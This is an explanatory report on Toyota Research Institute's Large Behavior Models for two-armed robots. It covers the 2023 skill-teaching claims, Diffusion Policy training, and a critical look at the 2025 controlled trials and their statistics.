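# Toyota Research Institute's Large Behavior Models for robots

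## The 2023 announcement: a skill in an afternoon and a target of 1,000

A Large Behavior Model (LBM) is a neural network that controls a robot. It learns from recordings of people carrying out many different tasks, and it turns camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction into movements. Gill Pratt, chief executive of Toyota Research Institute (TRI), coined the name, as his former head of robotics research, Russ Tedrake, recalled in Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026). It follows "large language model", the term for the kind of network behind ChatGPT. Toyota set up TRI in 2015, and the institute works on robotics, machine learning, driving and materials from offices in Los Altos, California, and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

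The term reached the public on 19 September 2023, when Toyota Research Institute (2023) reported in a press release that it had taught robots more than 60 dexterous skills, such as pouring liquids and using tools, "without writing a single line of new code". Each skill took "dozens" of demonstrations. TRI aimed for hundreds of skills by the end of 2023 and 1,000 by the end of 2024, and it presented the work as a step towards an LBM. Much of the coverage reduced this to the claim that a robot can learn a new skill in an afternoon.

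### Teaching instead of programming

Roboticists used to write a program for each task. A program that moves a cup has to find the cup, describe its position and shape in numbers, compute a grasp and a path, and handle whatever goes wrong. According to TRI's press release, this took many hours of coding and trial and error, for narrow tasks in tightly controlled settings. Cloth, dough and liquids were especially hard, because no short list of numbers can describe something like a crumpled towel. In *Dexterous Manipulation with Diffusion Policies*, the abstract of a talk at Princeton, Tedrake (2023) says the main attraction of learned skills is that they need no explicit description of the object.

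A policy replaces the program. It is a trained network that determines the robot's next action from its sensor data, and it learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. TRI's teachers made theirs by teleoperation, moving a pair of hand controls while the robot's two arms followed. *How TRI is using Generative AI to teach robots* (Crowe, 2023) explains that the controls work in both directions. The teacher's device sends its position to the robot as a command, the robot moves to match it, and any remaining gap comes back to the teacher's hands as a force. This feedback matters when both grippers hold one tool, because the arms can pull against each other with no visible sign. In one test, a teacher succeeded in all ten attempts to demonstrate egg beating with force feedback and failed every attempt without it.

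Behavior cloning turns the recordings into a policy. Each moment of a demonstration pairs the sensor readings with the movement the teacher commanded, and training adjusts the network until it can produce something close to that movement from the readings alone. TRI used a version called Diffusion Policy, which it developed with Shuran Song's group at Columbia University. Diffusion Policy produces a short sequence of movements by removing noise from random numbers. In behavior cloning the robot does not practise on its own, contrary to New Atlas' *Toyota upends robot learning*, which described it running thousands of physics simulations to find a technique.

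Engineers can do this training in one round or two. With two rounds, they pretrain the network on demonstrations of many tasks, then finetune it on demonstrations of a single task. An LBM depends on pretraining, but engineers probably trained the 2023 skills without it.

### What the afternoon covers

Teaching the robot a new skill took about a day, of which the afternoon was human teaching time. New Atlas quoted Ben Burchfiel, TRI's manager of dexterous manipulation, as saying that they could teach the robot in the afternoon, "let it learn overnight", and find a working behavior the next morning. Toyota Research Institute was less precise on its website, where it described teaching robots new skills "in as little as an afternoon".

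The teaching can take less time than that. According to Freethink's *Why Toyota is building a "kindergarten for robots"*, it takes an hour or two and anywhere from a few dozen to hundreds of demonstrations. Tedrake put the number at roughly 50 to 100. These figures fit TRI's later data. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) lists 46,063 demonstrations on real robots, totaling 468 hours. At about 37 seconds each, 100 demonstrations take about an hour to record, plus the time to put the objects back between attempts.

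The speed is credible, then, and it was a real change. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI is developing a new method to teach robots overnight*, Pratt contrasted it with machine learning that needed millions of training cases, when a robot would break down before it got through 10,000. The claim that "dozens" of demonstrations are enough is weaker, because a few dozen looks more like the minimum than the norm. TRI's 2025 training set averages about 120 demonstrations a task. The TRI LBM Team wrote that behavior cloning produces complex behaviors from "hundreds to thousands of demonstrations", and partly blamed poor results in one group of simulated tasks on two tasks that had only 49 demonstrations each.

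It is much less clear how well Burchfiel's "working" behavior performed. The press release calls the results "consistent, repeatable, and performant" but gives no success rates or number of attempts, and it reports no tests with new objects or in new rooms. The only success count in Crowe's report, from the egg-beating test, is for the human teacher.

TRI was more candid in the technical material that Crowe quoted on the same day, which said that "when we teach a robot a new skill, it is brittle." A skill works in conditions like those of the teaching session and less reliably elsewhere. Failures usually came from a changed camera view or background, objects that the teacher had not used, extra clutter, or situations from which no one had demonstrated a recovery. TRI traced that last problem to demonstrations that are "too clean". If the teacher never makes a mistake, a policy that only copies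 demonstrations has no example of how to recover from one. In Freethink's example, a robot that easily emptied a cup of ice into a clear sink could struggle when the sink was cluttered.

### One network or sixty

The press release describes "TRI's robot behavior model", in the singular, as learning from demonstrations and a language description of the goal. A reader could easily conclude that one network had learned all 60 skills.

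Other evidence also suggests a separate policy for each skill. Tedrake's abstract, written within weeks of the announcement, describes a pipeline that turns one batch of 50 to 100 demonstrations into one policy. It treats training on many tasks at once as work in progress, with LBMs at the end of a "plausible path". Lecture slides that the University of Washington (2024) put online, one of them bearing TRI's copyright notice, label the design "Original Single-Skill Architecture" and describe the method as a recipe for "decent but narrow skills". The same slides later present a multi-skill network as the next step. Tedrake told Automated in 2026 that LBMs were "the multitask version of diffusion policy". None of this evidence explicitly covers all 60 skills, but one policy per skill is by far the most likely reading.

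If each of the 60 skills has its own network, the sixty-first takes as much teaching as the first, and nothing the robot learned from flipping pancakes helps it peel potatoes. With an LBM, TRI is betting that a single network will need less teaching for each new skill as it learns more tasks. TRI announced this bet in September 2023 and showed a quick way to produce the data for it.

### The analogy with language models

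In its fullest statement of the comparison, which Crowe quoted, TRI said language models could "compose concepts in novel ways and learn from single examples". Some of this had already carried over to robots, which could pick up and place objects that were new to them. An LBM was to add physical skill, so that a robot could come up with new dexterous behaviors when it needed them. Tedrake told Freethink that he expected the next breakthrough once robots had learned enough skills to perform one that nobody had taught them. TRI was counting skills because it hoped to reach that point.

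The announcement was not a ChatGPT moment by TRI's own definition, because the 60 skills showed neither of the abilities it requires, though New Atlas thought it looked like "a ChatGPT moment for robotics". TRI began working with the robot maker Boston Dynamics in October 2024. After that, Pratt still described combining separately learned skills in a situation new to the robot as "the next challenge", according to Toyota Research Institute's *Behind the Threat to Tesla's Optimus Robot From Toyota and Boston Dynamics*.

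The analogy with language models is weakest on data. Developers of language models could start from internet text, which people had written for other reasons. No comparable store of robot movements exists, so someone has to record each demonstration. The TRI LBM Team called this "inherently slow and expensive", and large collections have taken months or years. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training Large Behavior Models*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), most of them at TRI, wrote that robot data is "orders of magnitude smaller" than the text and images used to train models of vision and language. They attribute robots' weaker grasp of meaning and space, and their poorer performance in unfamiliar settings, to this gap.

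Tedrake now disputes this framing. He told Automated that robot developers start from a model that has already learned common sense from the internet, and that they need only enough robot data to connect that knowledge to movement. This reasonably describes how many teams work in 2026. It does less to support the 2023 analogy, because the connecting data still has to come from robots or from people imitating them, and the egg-beating test suggests that force matters too, which video does not record.

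Testing also differs from that of language models, which a developer can score on stored text. Each movement a robot makes changes what it will see next, so, as Crowe reported, TRI could not judge a policy accurately without running it, generally on physical hardware. Tests on hardware take time and require a robot and a person to reset the table.

### What became of the 1,000

Freethink reported that TRI's interim goal was 200 skills by the end of 2023. TRI does not appear to have published a count for that deadline or for the end of 2024. In August 2024, The Robot Report's *RBR50 Spotlight* (2024) still gave the figure as "more than 60" and described 1,000 by the end of the year as a hope, although the award profile may have repeated the original press release. When TRI announced its large study in July 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that a single LBM could learn "hundreds"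 of tasks. No report can be found that TRI reached 1,000 skills, in 2024 or since.

The closest thing to a later count is that study's training set, for which the TRI LBM Team listed 532 tasks of its own: 362 on real robots, 41 in simulation, and 129 that people recorded with handheld grippers instead of a robot. Forty of the simulated tasks repeat real ones, which leaves at most 492 distinct tasks, and fewer if any of the handheld recordings overlap with the rest. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues reused the robot and simulation data, which still covered 403 tasks. Both studies also used 924 tasks from public datasets, but these don't count toward TRI's target of 1,000 because other laboratories recorded them on other robots.

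On the most generous count, then, TRI had about half the target number some six months after the deadline. Counting tasks in a dataset is also a looser standard than counting skills, because a task is included once people have recorded themselves doing it, whether or not any robot can then do it alone. The TRI LBM Team measured real-robot performance on three of the 362 real-robot tasks in its training set, and on five new tasks that it had kept out of pretraining. The study has no real-robot figures for the other 359, which may work well or badly.

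The main obstacle may have been testing the skills. Teaching time is very unlikely to have been, since at an hour or two per skill, one person could teach 1,000 skills in 25 to 50 working weeks. TRI's 2025 protocol called for 50 real-world attempts per task for each policy under each set of conditions. At that rate, testing 1,000 skills with one policy each under a single set of conditions would take 50,000 attempts, compared with the 1,800 reported in the whole study.

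TRI may also have decided that the number of skills was the wrong goal. The University of Washington slides rank data quality above quantity and list reliability and benchmarking among the remaining problems. If TRI agreed, dropping the target was sensible, though it would have been better to say so.

### What the videos could establish

In the September 2023 videos, a robot rolled out pizza dough and spread sauce on it with no code written for the task. This was new, and it proved that the arms and the training method could do the work. Tedrake said at the time that even a year earlier he would not have predicted such varied dexterity.

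But a video of a success does not show how often the robot fails. A policy that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A viewer also cannot tell whether the bowl, lighting and camera were the same as during teaching, and TRI itself listed a changed camera view among the things that break a skill.

Publishing a success rate would have been of limited help. The TRI LBM Team pointed out that experimenters can raise the rate by varying the starting arrangements less, or lower it by varying them more, and it deliberately aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time. It put more weight on comparisons in which two policies attempt the same task from the same starting arrangements, in random order, and the person scoring them does not know which one is running.

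## How a Large Behavior Model is built and trained

TRI's 2025 LBM is a larger version of Diffusion Policy, trained on many tasks instead of one. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), by a team from Columbia, TRI and MIT, introduced the method to solve a problem with behavior cloning. People do the same task in different ways, and a network that averages their movements can produce one that nobody would make.

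### Why averaging fails

In one of the team's test tasks, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The arm can go around the block on the left or the right to get behind it. If half the demonstrations swing 10 cm left and half swing 10 cm right, a network that minimizes the squared difference between its output and the recorded movements does best by outputting the average, which is zero, so the arm runs straight into the block.

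Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different movements, so in principle it can go left or right instead of averaging the two. Across 15 tasks, Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% over the best methods of the time. On a real robot, their policy succeeded in 95% of attempts at the block task, while the best versions of two older methods reached 20% and 0%.

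### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts with a recorded action sequence, a short run of consecutive movements from a demonstration. The training program picks a noise level at random and adds random noise of that size to every number in the sequence. The network receives the noisy sequence, along with what the robot sensed at that moment, and has to predict the noise. Its error, or loss, is

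$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lVert \varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k) \rVert^2$$

Here $O_t$ stands for the observations at time $t$, $k$ is the noise level and $\varepsilon_k$ is the added noise. Adding this noise to the recorded sequence $A_t^0$ gives $A_t^k = A_t^0 + \varepsilon_k$. The network is $\varepsilon_\theta$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. If a recorded value is 0.40 and the noise is 0.25, the network receives 0.65 and should output 0.25. An output of 0.20 adds 0.0025 to the loss.

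When the robot is working, there is no recording to start from. The policy fills the sequence with random numbers, $A_t^K$, and cleans it up in $K$ steps:

$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\,\bigl(A_t^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k)\bigr)$$

Each step subtracts a portion $\gamma$ of the predicted noise and rescales the result by $\alpha$. A fixed schedule sets $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ for each step. After the last step, $A_t^0$ is the movement for the robot to make. Chi and colleagues' general formula also adds a little fresh noise at every step, but the LBM's formula does not, so the observations and the starting numbers fully determine the movement.

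More steps make the robot wait longer. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used only 10 steps on their real robots. Those 10 steps took a tenth of a second on one graphics card. The TRI LBM Team did not report the value of $K$ for the LBM.

### Whether it really keeps both routes

Evidence now looks weaker than it did in 2023 for the usual explanation of Diffusion Policy's success, which is that it preserves different ways of doing a task. Chi and colleagues found that their policy approached a block about equally often from either side. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports the opposite for a similar task, in which the robot can turn the block clockwise or counterclockwise. Each of ten trained policies could settle almost entirely on one direction, even though every training batch contained both equally. Different policies favored different directions, so the shape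 of the task was not the cause.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), a team that included two TRI researchers, studied flow matching in *Much Ado About Noising*. Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion that also turns noise into movements step by step. On 28 benchmarks, they compared it with networks of the same design that predict the movement directly. The two performed about equally well on most tasks, with clear gaps only on tasks that needed high precision. In one of these, hanging up a tool, the team averaged the policy's outputs from 64 random starts, and success fell only from 80% to 76%. If the policy had been choosing between distinct routes, averaging them should have caused a much larger drop. Pan and colleagues attribute flow matching's success to its step-by-step correction combined with noise during training.

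This is strong evidence for single tasks, where a policy that always goes left still gets the block to the target. It may apply less well to LBMs, because some of the pretraining data pairs one vague instruction with many different movements.

### Inside the 2025 model

The LBM controls two robot arms at a table. Its inputs are a written instruction, the position and orientation of each gripper, how far each gripper is open, and images from up to six cameras (two fixed above the scene and up to two on each wrist). It receives no force or touch data, although force feedback had been decisive for the human teacher in the egg-beating test.

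CLIP, a pair of networks pretrained to match pictures with their captions, turns the images and the instruction into lists of numbers. One CLIP image encoder serves all the cameras, and TRI finetunes it while training the rest of the model, at a tenth of the learning rate. Earlier tests by Chi and colleagues support finetuning the image encoder. On a simulated task, a policy with the same type of encoder succeeded 22% of the time when they trained the encoder from scratch, 70% when they left the pretrained version unchanged, and 98% when they finetuned it. TRI leaves the CLIP text encoder unchanged and trains only a small layer on top of it.

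The model joins these numbers to the robot's state. Observations from two moments make a list of 6,732 numbers, which goes to a diffusion transformer, the part that predicts the noise. In each of the transformer's eight blocks, the observations and the noise level adjust the scale and offset of the values passing through.

The policy outputs a sequence of 16 time steps with 20 values each. Each arm uses 10 of the 20 values: three for position, six for orientation and one for the gripper's opening. At 10 steps a second, the sequence covers 1.6 seconds. The robot carries out the first eight steps, or 0.8 seconds, and then the policy takes in new observations and outputs a new sequence.

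Planning in sequences keeps the robot from going left at one step and right at the next. It also helps with pauses in the demonstrations, which can cause a policy that plans one step at a time to get stuck. However, it slows the robot's reactions. If a cup slips just after a plan begins, the policy cannot respond for most of a second. Chi and colleagues found that carrying out eight steps was the best compromise on most of their tasks.

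TRI also tried other designs. *Data from* (2026), its archive of the study's raw results, covers versions with flow matching and with a U-Net, an older type of network.

### What goes into the training data

The TRI LBM Team pretrained the model on about 1,695 hours of demonstrations. Two-thirds of that time came from other laboratories, but the team did not use every hour equally. It set weights that determine how often each source appears in training, which gives a very different picture of the mixture:

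| Source | Hours | Share of hours | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI teleoperation of real two-armed robots | 468 | 28% | 48% |
| TRI teleoperation in simulation | 45 | 3% | 24% |
| TRI handheld grippers | 32 | 2% | 5% |
| Outside robot data | about 1,150 | 68% | 23% |

An hour of simulation therefore carries about 26 times as much weight in training as an hour of outside data. During pretraining, the network trains on each moment of simulation roughly 18 times, compared with three or four times for TRI's real-robot data. TRI calls the proportion of simulation data small on its project page, which is true of its share of the hours but not of its share of the training. TRI included simulation data to test the same network in simulation and on real robots.

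The outside data comes from the public Open X-Embodiment collection, which TRI had to adapt. For robots with only one arm, TRI filled in zeros for the other and randomly swapped left and right. It gave recordings without an instruction the generic one "do something useful". TRI's own demonstrations are better labeled, with one instruction written by a person and five rewordings by ChatGPT.

People used the handheld grippers in everyday settings outside the laboratory. This is a cheap way to add variety, but the 32 hours of data collected this way were a small part of this model's training data.

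### Pretraining, then finetuning

Pretraining took 48,000 steps. In each step, the network processed 2,560 samples and adjusted its weights, for a total of about 123 million samples. TRI randomly cropped the images and varied their color and brightness, which should make the policy less sensitive to small changes in camera view and lighting.

For finetuning, TRI used 320 samples a step and a learning rate 15 times lower, training for 30,000 steps on a real task and 10,000 on a simulated one. The single-task baseline has the same design but starts without robot pretraining. TRI trained it on the task for longer, with 100,000 steps for a real task and 25,000 for a simulated one.

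Finetuning partly undoes the idea of one network for everything. The pretrained LBM is a single network that can attempt hundreds of tasks, but each finetuned specialist has its own copy of the weights. The specialists share only the pretrained weights they started from, and TRI is betting that this shared start will reduce the teaching needed for each new skill.

### Putting movements on one scale

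The numbers in a demonstration vary widely in size, and the network learns best when they all cover a similar range. Normalization rescales them. For each value $x$, the TRI LBM Team computed

$$y = \min\left(\max\left(-1.5,\; 2\,\frac{x - x^{0.02}}{x^{0.98} - x^{0.02}} - 1\right),\; 1.5\right)$$

where $x^{0.02}$ and $x^{0.98}$ are the 2nd and 98th percentiles of that quantity in the data. Suppose these are −10 cm and 30 cm. A movement of 20 cm becomes 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5. A movement of 60 cm would become 2.5, so the formula cuts it to 1.5, the same value as a movement of 40 cm. A few extreme recordings therefore cannot squeeze all the ordinary ones into a narrow band.

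TRI calculated the percentiles separately for each of the 16 time steps, because it measures movements from the gripper's current position, and the gripper can travel much further in 1.6 seconds than in a tenth of a second. If, for example, the first step usually stayed within 2 cm and the last within 30 cm, a shared scale would make a 1 cm error in the first step look negligible, even though the robot makes that movement immediately. TRI did not rescale the orientation values, because they already lie between −1 and 1 and rescaling would corrupt them.

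According to the TRI LBM Team, choices like this often affect performance more than changes to the architecture or the algorithm. In the team's own pretraining, a coding error applied the wrong source's percentiles to some samples.

### Cutting the motionless openings

Some demonstrations begin with the robot standing still, because the operator was slow to start or the recording began before the controls had loaded. A policy trained on these moments can learn to keep the robot still. The scene then doesn't change, so the policy may repeat the same behavior until time runs out.

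As a remedy, TRI deleted everything before a gripper had moved 5 cm or turned 15 degrees from its starting position. This filter removed 3.3% of the real-robot data and 11.7% of the simulation data. In simulation, single-task policies improved. The pretrained LBM also started moving sooner, but it did the wrong task more often. Single-task policies clearly beat it on three of 16 simulated tasks without the filter and on six with it.

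The TRI LBM Team suspects that the network learns to use the instruction from the opening moments, when the scene can look identical for several tasks and only the instruction distinguishes them. The filter also deletes the first few centimeters of each reach, which may be where the robot's choice of object first becomes visible. As a compromise, TRI pretrained on the full data and filtered only for finetuning and single-task training in simulation. It did not filter the data for real tasks because testing the change on hardware would have been expensive. The real robots did not have the same trouble getting started.

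### The controller underneath

The network outputs where each gripper should go, and a separate controller works out how the arm's joints must turn to get it there. The controller also handles collision avoidance. Human teachers' commands also pass through this controller, so the demonstrations already reflect its limits.

The TRI LBM Team mentions collision avoidance in only one sentence and does not claim to guarantee it. Controllers that avoid collisions usually rely on a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings, and they change or stop a movement that would bring two modeled parts too close together. This can keep the arms from hitting each other or the table, whatever the network outputs. It does not protect an object or a hand that is missing from the model. It also cannot prevent all contact, because the robot has to touch things to do its work, and the controller cannot tell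 whether a knife is cutting the right object. In TRI's real-world trials, the last safeguard was a person instructed to end any attempt that became dangerous.

### A small language encoder

CLIP's text encoder condenses the whole instruction into one short list of numbers. It was trained on captions, which name what is in a picture, so it has limited preparation for instructions about what to do. The TRI LBM Team partly blames this small encoder for the pretrained model's unreliable response to instructions. Hugging Face's *Multitask DiT Policy*, an open-source version of the design, comes with a similar warning that the robot sometimes does a different task from the one it was given.

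A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces CLIP with a much larger network that has learned to answer questions about images and to process pictures and words together. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the LBM with two well-known VLAs, Nvidia's GR00T N1 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, whose action networks use the larger network's internal calculations. Hugging Face's version of the LBM has about 450 million parameters, while many VLAs have several billion. Tedrake's argument that robots now start with common sense from the internet fits VLAs much better than the 2025 LBM, in which only CLIP was trained on internet data.

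TRI has since moved in this direction, and it now treats VLAs as one kind of LBM. Lin and colleagues replaced CLIP with PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and kept an eight-layer action network modeled on the LBM's. They found that the new design helped with unseen tasks and distribution shift even though the vision-language model still passed only a compact summary to the action network, so the narrow connection in the 2025 design was probably not its main weakness. When they trained the new model on robot data alone, it got worse at interpreting images and language, and they had to mix in other material, such as questions about pictures, to restore that ability.

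## Controlled trials: what training on many tasks adds

TRI's July 2025 study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, tested the company's hypothesis that a network trained on many tasks needs less training to learn a new one. It compared a finetuned LBM with a single-task baseline that had no robot pretraining. The finetuned LBM did better overall, but its lead varied a lot from task to task, and an LBM without finetuning had no consistent advantage.

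*Science Robotics* published the study (Barreiros, Beaulieu, Bhat et al.) in 2026, with the same main conclusions as the preprint. *Data from*, the archive TRI released that April, adds simulated trials of the flow-matching and U-Net versions on new tasks, which test whether the benefit of pretraining depends on one network design. The archive also lists a different significance test from the preprint, so borderline results may differ between the two versions. The counts below come from the preprint.

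### How TRI ran the trials

A rollout is one attempt by a policy at a task, from a set starting arrangement. TRI ran 1,800 rollouts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, with 50 real or about 200 simulated rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition. TRI used 1,200 of the real rollouts to test three seen tasks, meaning tasks in the pretraining data, and the other 600 to test five unseen tasks.

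For each starting arrangement, an operator ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which policy was running. Between rollouts, the operator reset the table by matching the live camera view to an image of that arrangement. In simulation, the same random seed gave every policy the same start.

TRI scored the rollouts in two ways. The success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot finishes the whole task. Task completion is the share of a task's intermediate steps that the robot achieves. Setting a breakfast table has 12 steps, from opening a cabinet to putting a spoon on the tray. A robot that completes nine of them scores 75% for task completion, but the rollout counts as a failure.

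TRI also tested policies under distribution shift, meaning conditions that differ from training. On real robots, it moved a task to a station that was not in the task's finetuning data, or added new objects and clutter. In simulation, it mostly changed appearances, such as lighting, textures and camera settings. The team had tried various shifts informally and avoided those that made too many rollouts fail, since two failing policies are hard to compare. The results therefore cover moderate changes, not the most severe ones that a home or factory could produce.

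### Where the finetuned model won

This table counts the comparisons with a statistically significant difference in success rate:

| Tasks | Conditions | Finetuned LBM better | Baseline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, real | Normal | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Seen, real | Shifted | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Seen, simulated | Normal | 3 of 16 | 1 |
| Seen, simulated | Shifted | 10 of 16 | 1 |
| Unseen and long, real | Normal | 2 of 5 | 0 |
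| Unseen and long, simulated | Normal | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Unseen and long, simulated | Shifted | 1 of 5 | 0 |

When TRI pooled the tasks in each group, the finetuned LBM outperformed the baseline in every group. The most striking change came under distribution shift, where the number of individual simulated tasks on which the LBM beat the baseline rose from three to ten. Both kinds of policy generally got worse under the shift, but the baseline's performance fell more. The real-robot tests add little to this finding because TRI made only five comparisons under shift, all on the same three tasks. The evidence for robustness therefore comes mainly from simulated changes of appearance.

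The gap between the finetuned LBM and the baseline differed sharply across two of the real tasks. The finetuned LBM succeeded in putting a kiwi in the center of the table 82% of the time, compared with 44% for the baseline. In turning a mug the right way up, the LBM succeeded 88% of the time and the baseline 84%. TRI had 49 real demonstrations of the kiwi task and 490 of the mug task, so pretraining may help most when demonstrations are scarce. But two tasks are too few to establish that, and the baseline's high success rate on the mug task left little room for improvement.

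In simulation, the success rates for the kiwi were different, at 13.5% for the baseline and 9% for the finetuned LBM. Time limits explain part of the difference from the real-world results. The simulator stopped each rollout at a fixed time, while human operators let a robot continue until it succeeded, got stuck or became dangerous. When TRI applied the simulator's limit to the real rollouts, the baseline fell to 20% and the finetuned LBM to 70%. Some real successes had come after the robot first did the wrong task. One likely cause of the finetuned LBM's remaining gap, between 70% and 9%, is that it had trouble getting started only in simulation.

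The same problem caused the LBM's worst result relative to the baseline. In the simulated task TurnCupUpsideDown, the baseline succeeded in 68.5% of rollouts and the finetuned LBM in 33.5%. In 89 of the LBM's 200 rollouts, the robot stayed in its starting position until time ran out. When it did move, it succeeded about 60% of the time, so standing still accounts for most of the difference. The LBM probably learned this behavior from the motionless openings in its pretraining data.

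### The pretrained model on its own

Without finetuning, a single network had a success rate above zero on every seen task under normal conditions, but it could not replace policies trained on a single task. On real robots, it was significantly worse than the single-task baseline in three of eight comparisons and better in none. It succeeded in 20% of kiwi rollouts and 56% of mug rollouts. In simulation, it beat the baseline on three or four of the 16 tasks, depending on conditions, and lost on a similar number.

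The TRI LBM Team attributes the pretrained LBM's failures partly to its unreliable response to instructions. Recordings of the simulated kiwi task support this explanation. The pretrained LBM often handled the wrong object, while the single-task policy, which needs no instructions, went for the kiwi but fumbled it. TRI reported "promising early signs" from larger VLA prototypes but gave no results for them.

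### New tasks with many steps

TRI deliberately chose five hard, unseen real-world tasks: clearing a kitchen counter, cleaning a litter box, setting a breakfast table, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, and coring and slicing an apple. The apple task can take three minutes and ends with the robot wiping the knife, sheathing it and putting it away.

The finetuned LBM had a significantly better success rate on two of the five tasks, but significantly better task completion on four. This is partly because task completion is a finer measure. If two policies almost never finish, their success rates are nearly the same, even when one usually gets much further. In the apple and bicycle tasks, the finetuned LBM always completed at least part of the job, while the baseline sometimes achieved nothing.

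This is useful evidence for researchers that pretraining carries over to tasks unlike those in the training data. It is less useful to someone who needs a robot to finish a job such as slicing apples, because task completion gives equal credit to each step. A robot that fits a bicycle's rotor but does not tighten it still earns credit, even though the repair is unfinished.

### How much teaching it saves

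The breakfast table task is the clearest example. TRI trained the baseline on all 229 demonstrations, and the baseline never finished the task in 50 rollouts. The LBM had significantly better task completion after finetuning on only 15% of the demonstrations, or about 34. Pretraining therefore replaced at least 195 demonstrations on this task.

TRI's broader estimate comes from five simulated kitchen tasks with 392 demonstrations each. The finetuned LBM needed less than 30% of the demonstrations, or under 118 per task, to match a baseline trained on all of them. TRI estimated this figure by interpolation because it tested only 15%, 50% and 100% of the data.

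The published savings are similar numbers expressed in different ways. Needing 30% of the data means using 3.3 times less. The preprint's "3-5x less" means needing 20% to 33%, and the "up to 80 percent less" in Robotics and Automation News is the largest saving in that range. The breakfast result would be 85% less, but it is one task. TRI's project page limits the claim to "challenging settings requiring robustness to a variety of environmental factors", a condition missing from the press figure. The saving is real, but "about a third of the data, on hard tasks" is a safer summary than "80% less".

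These figures exclude pretraining, for which TRI recorded 64,262 demonstrations of its own. If each new task saved 195 demonstrations, TRI would need about 330 new tasks to make up for them. Measured in hours, the break-even point would probably come sooner, because breakfast demonstrations are longer than most. Pretraining makes economic sense for a laboratory or company that plans to teach many tasks, but much less for one that needs only a few and has to collect the pretraining data itself.

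### More pretraining data

TRI also pretrained models on a quarter, half, and all of its own tasks, and on all of them plus the outside data. It then finetuned each model on the five simulated kitchen tasks. With 15% of the finetuning demonstrations, task completion rose with each increase in pretraining, from the single-task baseline to the full mixture, and every difference was significant. The outside data helped even though it came from other robots. With plenty of demonstrations of the new task, the amount of pretraining mattered less.

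The TRI LBM Team calls these results "scaling laws" and found no sudden jumps in performance. The team tested four amounts of data, which is enough to show steady improvement in this range but not to predict the effect of ten times as much data. TRI did not repeat the experiment on real robots.

### Why 50 rollouts are not many

Suppose a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 rollouts. Its measured success rate is 50%, but chance could easily have made it higher or lower. An approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

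$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.5 \pm 0.14$$

or 36% to 64%. With five successes in ten rollouts, the interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

Comparing two policies is harder still, because both measurements are uncertain. If one policy truly succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%, a standard test with 50 rollouts per policy has about a one in six chance of detecting the difference. When the test does detect it, the measured gap will be at least 20 points, twice the real one. Detecting this difference four times out of five would take nearly 400 rollouts per policy.

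The TRI LBM Team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise", since 50 rollouts per task is more than usual in the field. The warning also applies to parts of the team's own study, where a useful improvement could exist even though the real-robot comparisons show no significant difference. The pooled results are more precise, because five tasks with 50 rollouts each give 250 rollouts per policy and an interval of about 6 percentage points either way.

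TRI limited the chance of finding a difference where none existed to about 5% on each task, but did not adjust for the number of tasks. Across 16 tasks, chance alone could produce about one false difference. The three wins and one loss in normal simulation are therefore weak evidence when counted task by task, but chance cannot plausibly explain the ten wins under distribution shift.

### Errors and missing checks

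TRI discovered the normalization error in its pretraining only after the trials. Repeating everything would have taken too many resources, so it retrained the model correctly and retested it, without finetuning, on the 16 seen tasks in simulation. The correction made little difference in normal conditions, but under distribution shift the corrected model was significantly better on four tasks and overall. The error probably made the LBM look worse than it should have, so it is less likely to undermine the finding that pretraining helps. TRI did not report correcting the finetuned models or testing any corrected model on real robots.

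A more serious gap is that TRI did not repeat the training runs. Training is partly random, so the same data and design can produce a better or worse policy each time. TRI's intervals account for random variation between rollouts but not between training runs. Testing several tasks helps somewhat, because each has its own finetuning run, but the main comparisons all start from one pretrained model.

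Scoring mistakes matter less. A second group of people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts, including some from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original scorers on 2.3% of the success scores and 6.3% of all the scoring questions. The scorers did not know which policy they were watching, so their mistakes should not favor either one.

The success rates are a poor measure of how ready the robots are for work, because they depend on how hard TRI made the tasks and, as the kiwi example shows, on the time limit. An 82% success rate applies only to the task tested, with the starting positions used and an operator willing to wait.

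### Training on more than robot data

In 2026, TRI followed up with a study of co-training, which means training a policy on its own robot's demonstrations together with other kinds of data. Lin and colleagues, who presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, trained 89 VLA policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts. They compared five kinds of additional data:

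- questions and answers about pictures
- written descriptions of the robot's movements
- demonstrations from other robots
- videos of people, filmed from their own viewpoint
- robot movements compressed into short codes

They also varied the timing, adding the data in a first round of training, alongside the robot data, or both.

Training on pictures with questions, written descriptions and other robots' demonstrations all helped policies handle distribution shift, unseen tasks and instructions. Human video helped when GPT-5 described the movements in words. When the team turned the video into movement codes, it helped only policies with little robot data. Codes for the robot's own movements had no significant overall benefit, and one version worsened performance on unseen tasks. In the longer preprint, Lin and colleagues had policies write out intermediate descriptions before moving, and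 found no advantage over simply training on those descriptions.

Co-training made the policies more versatile, but no kind of additional data significantly changed their performance on seen tasks.

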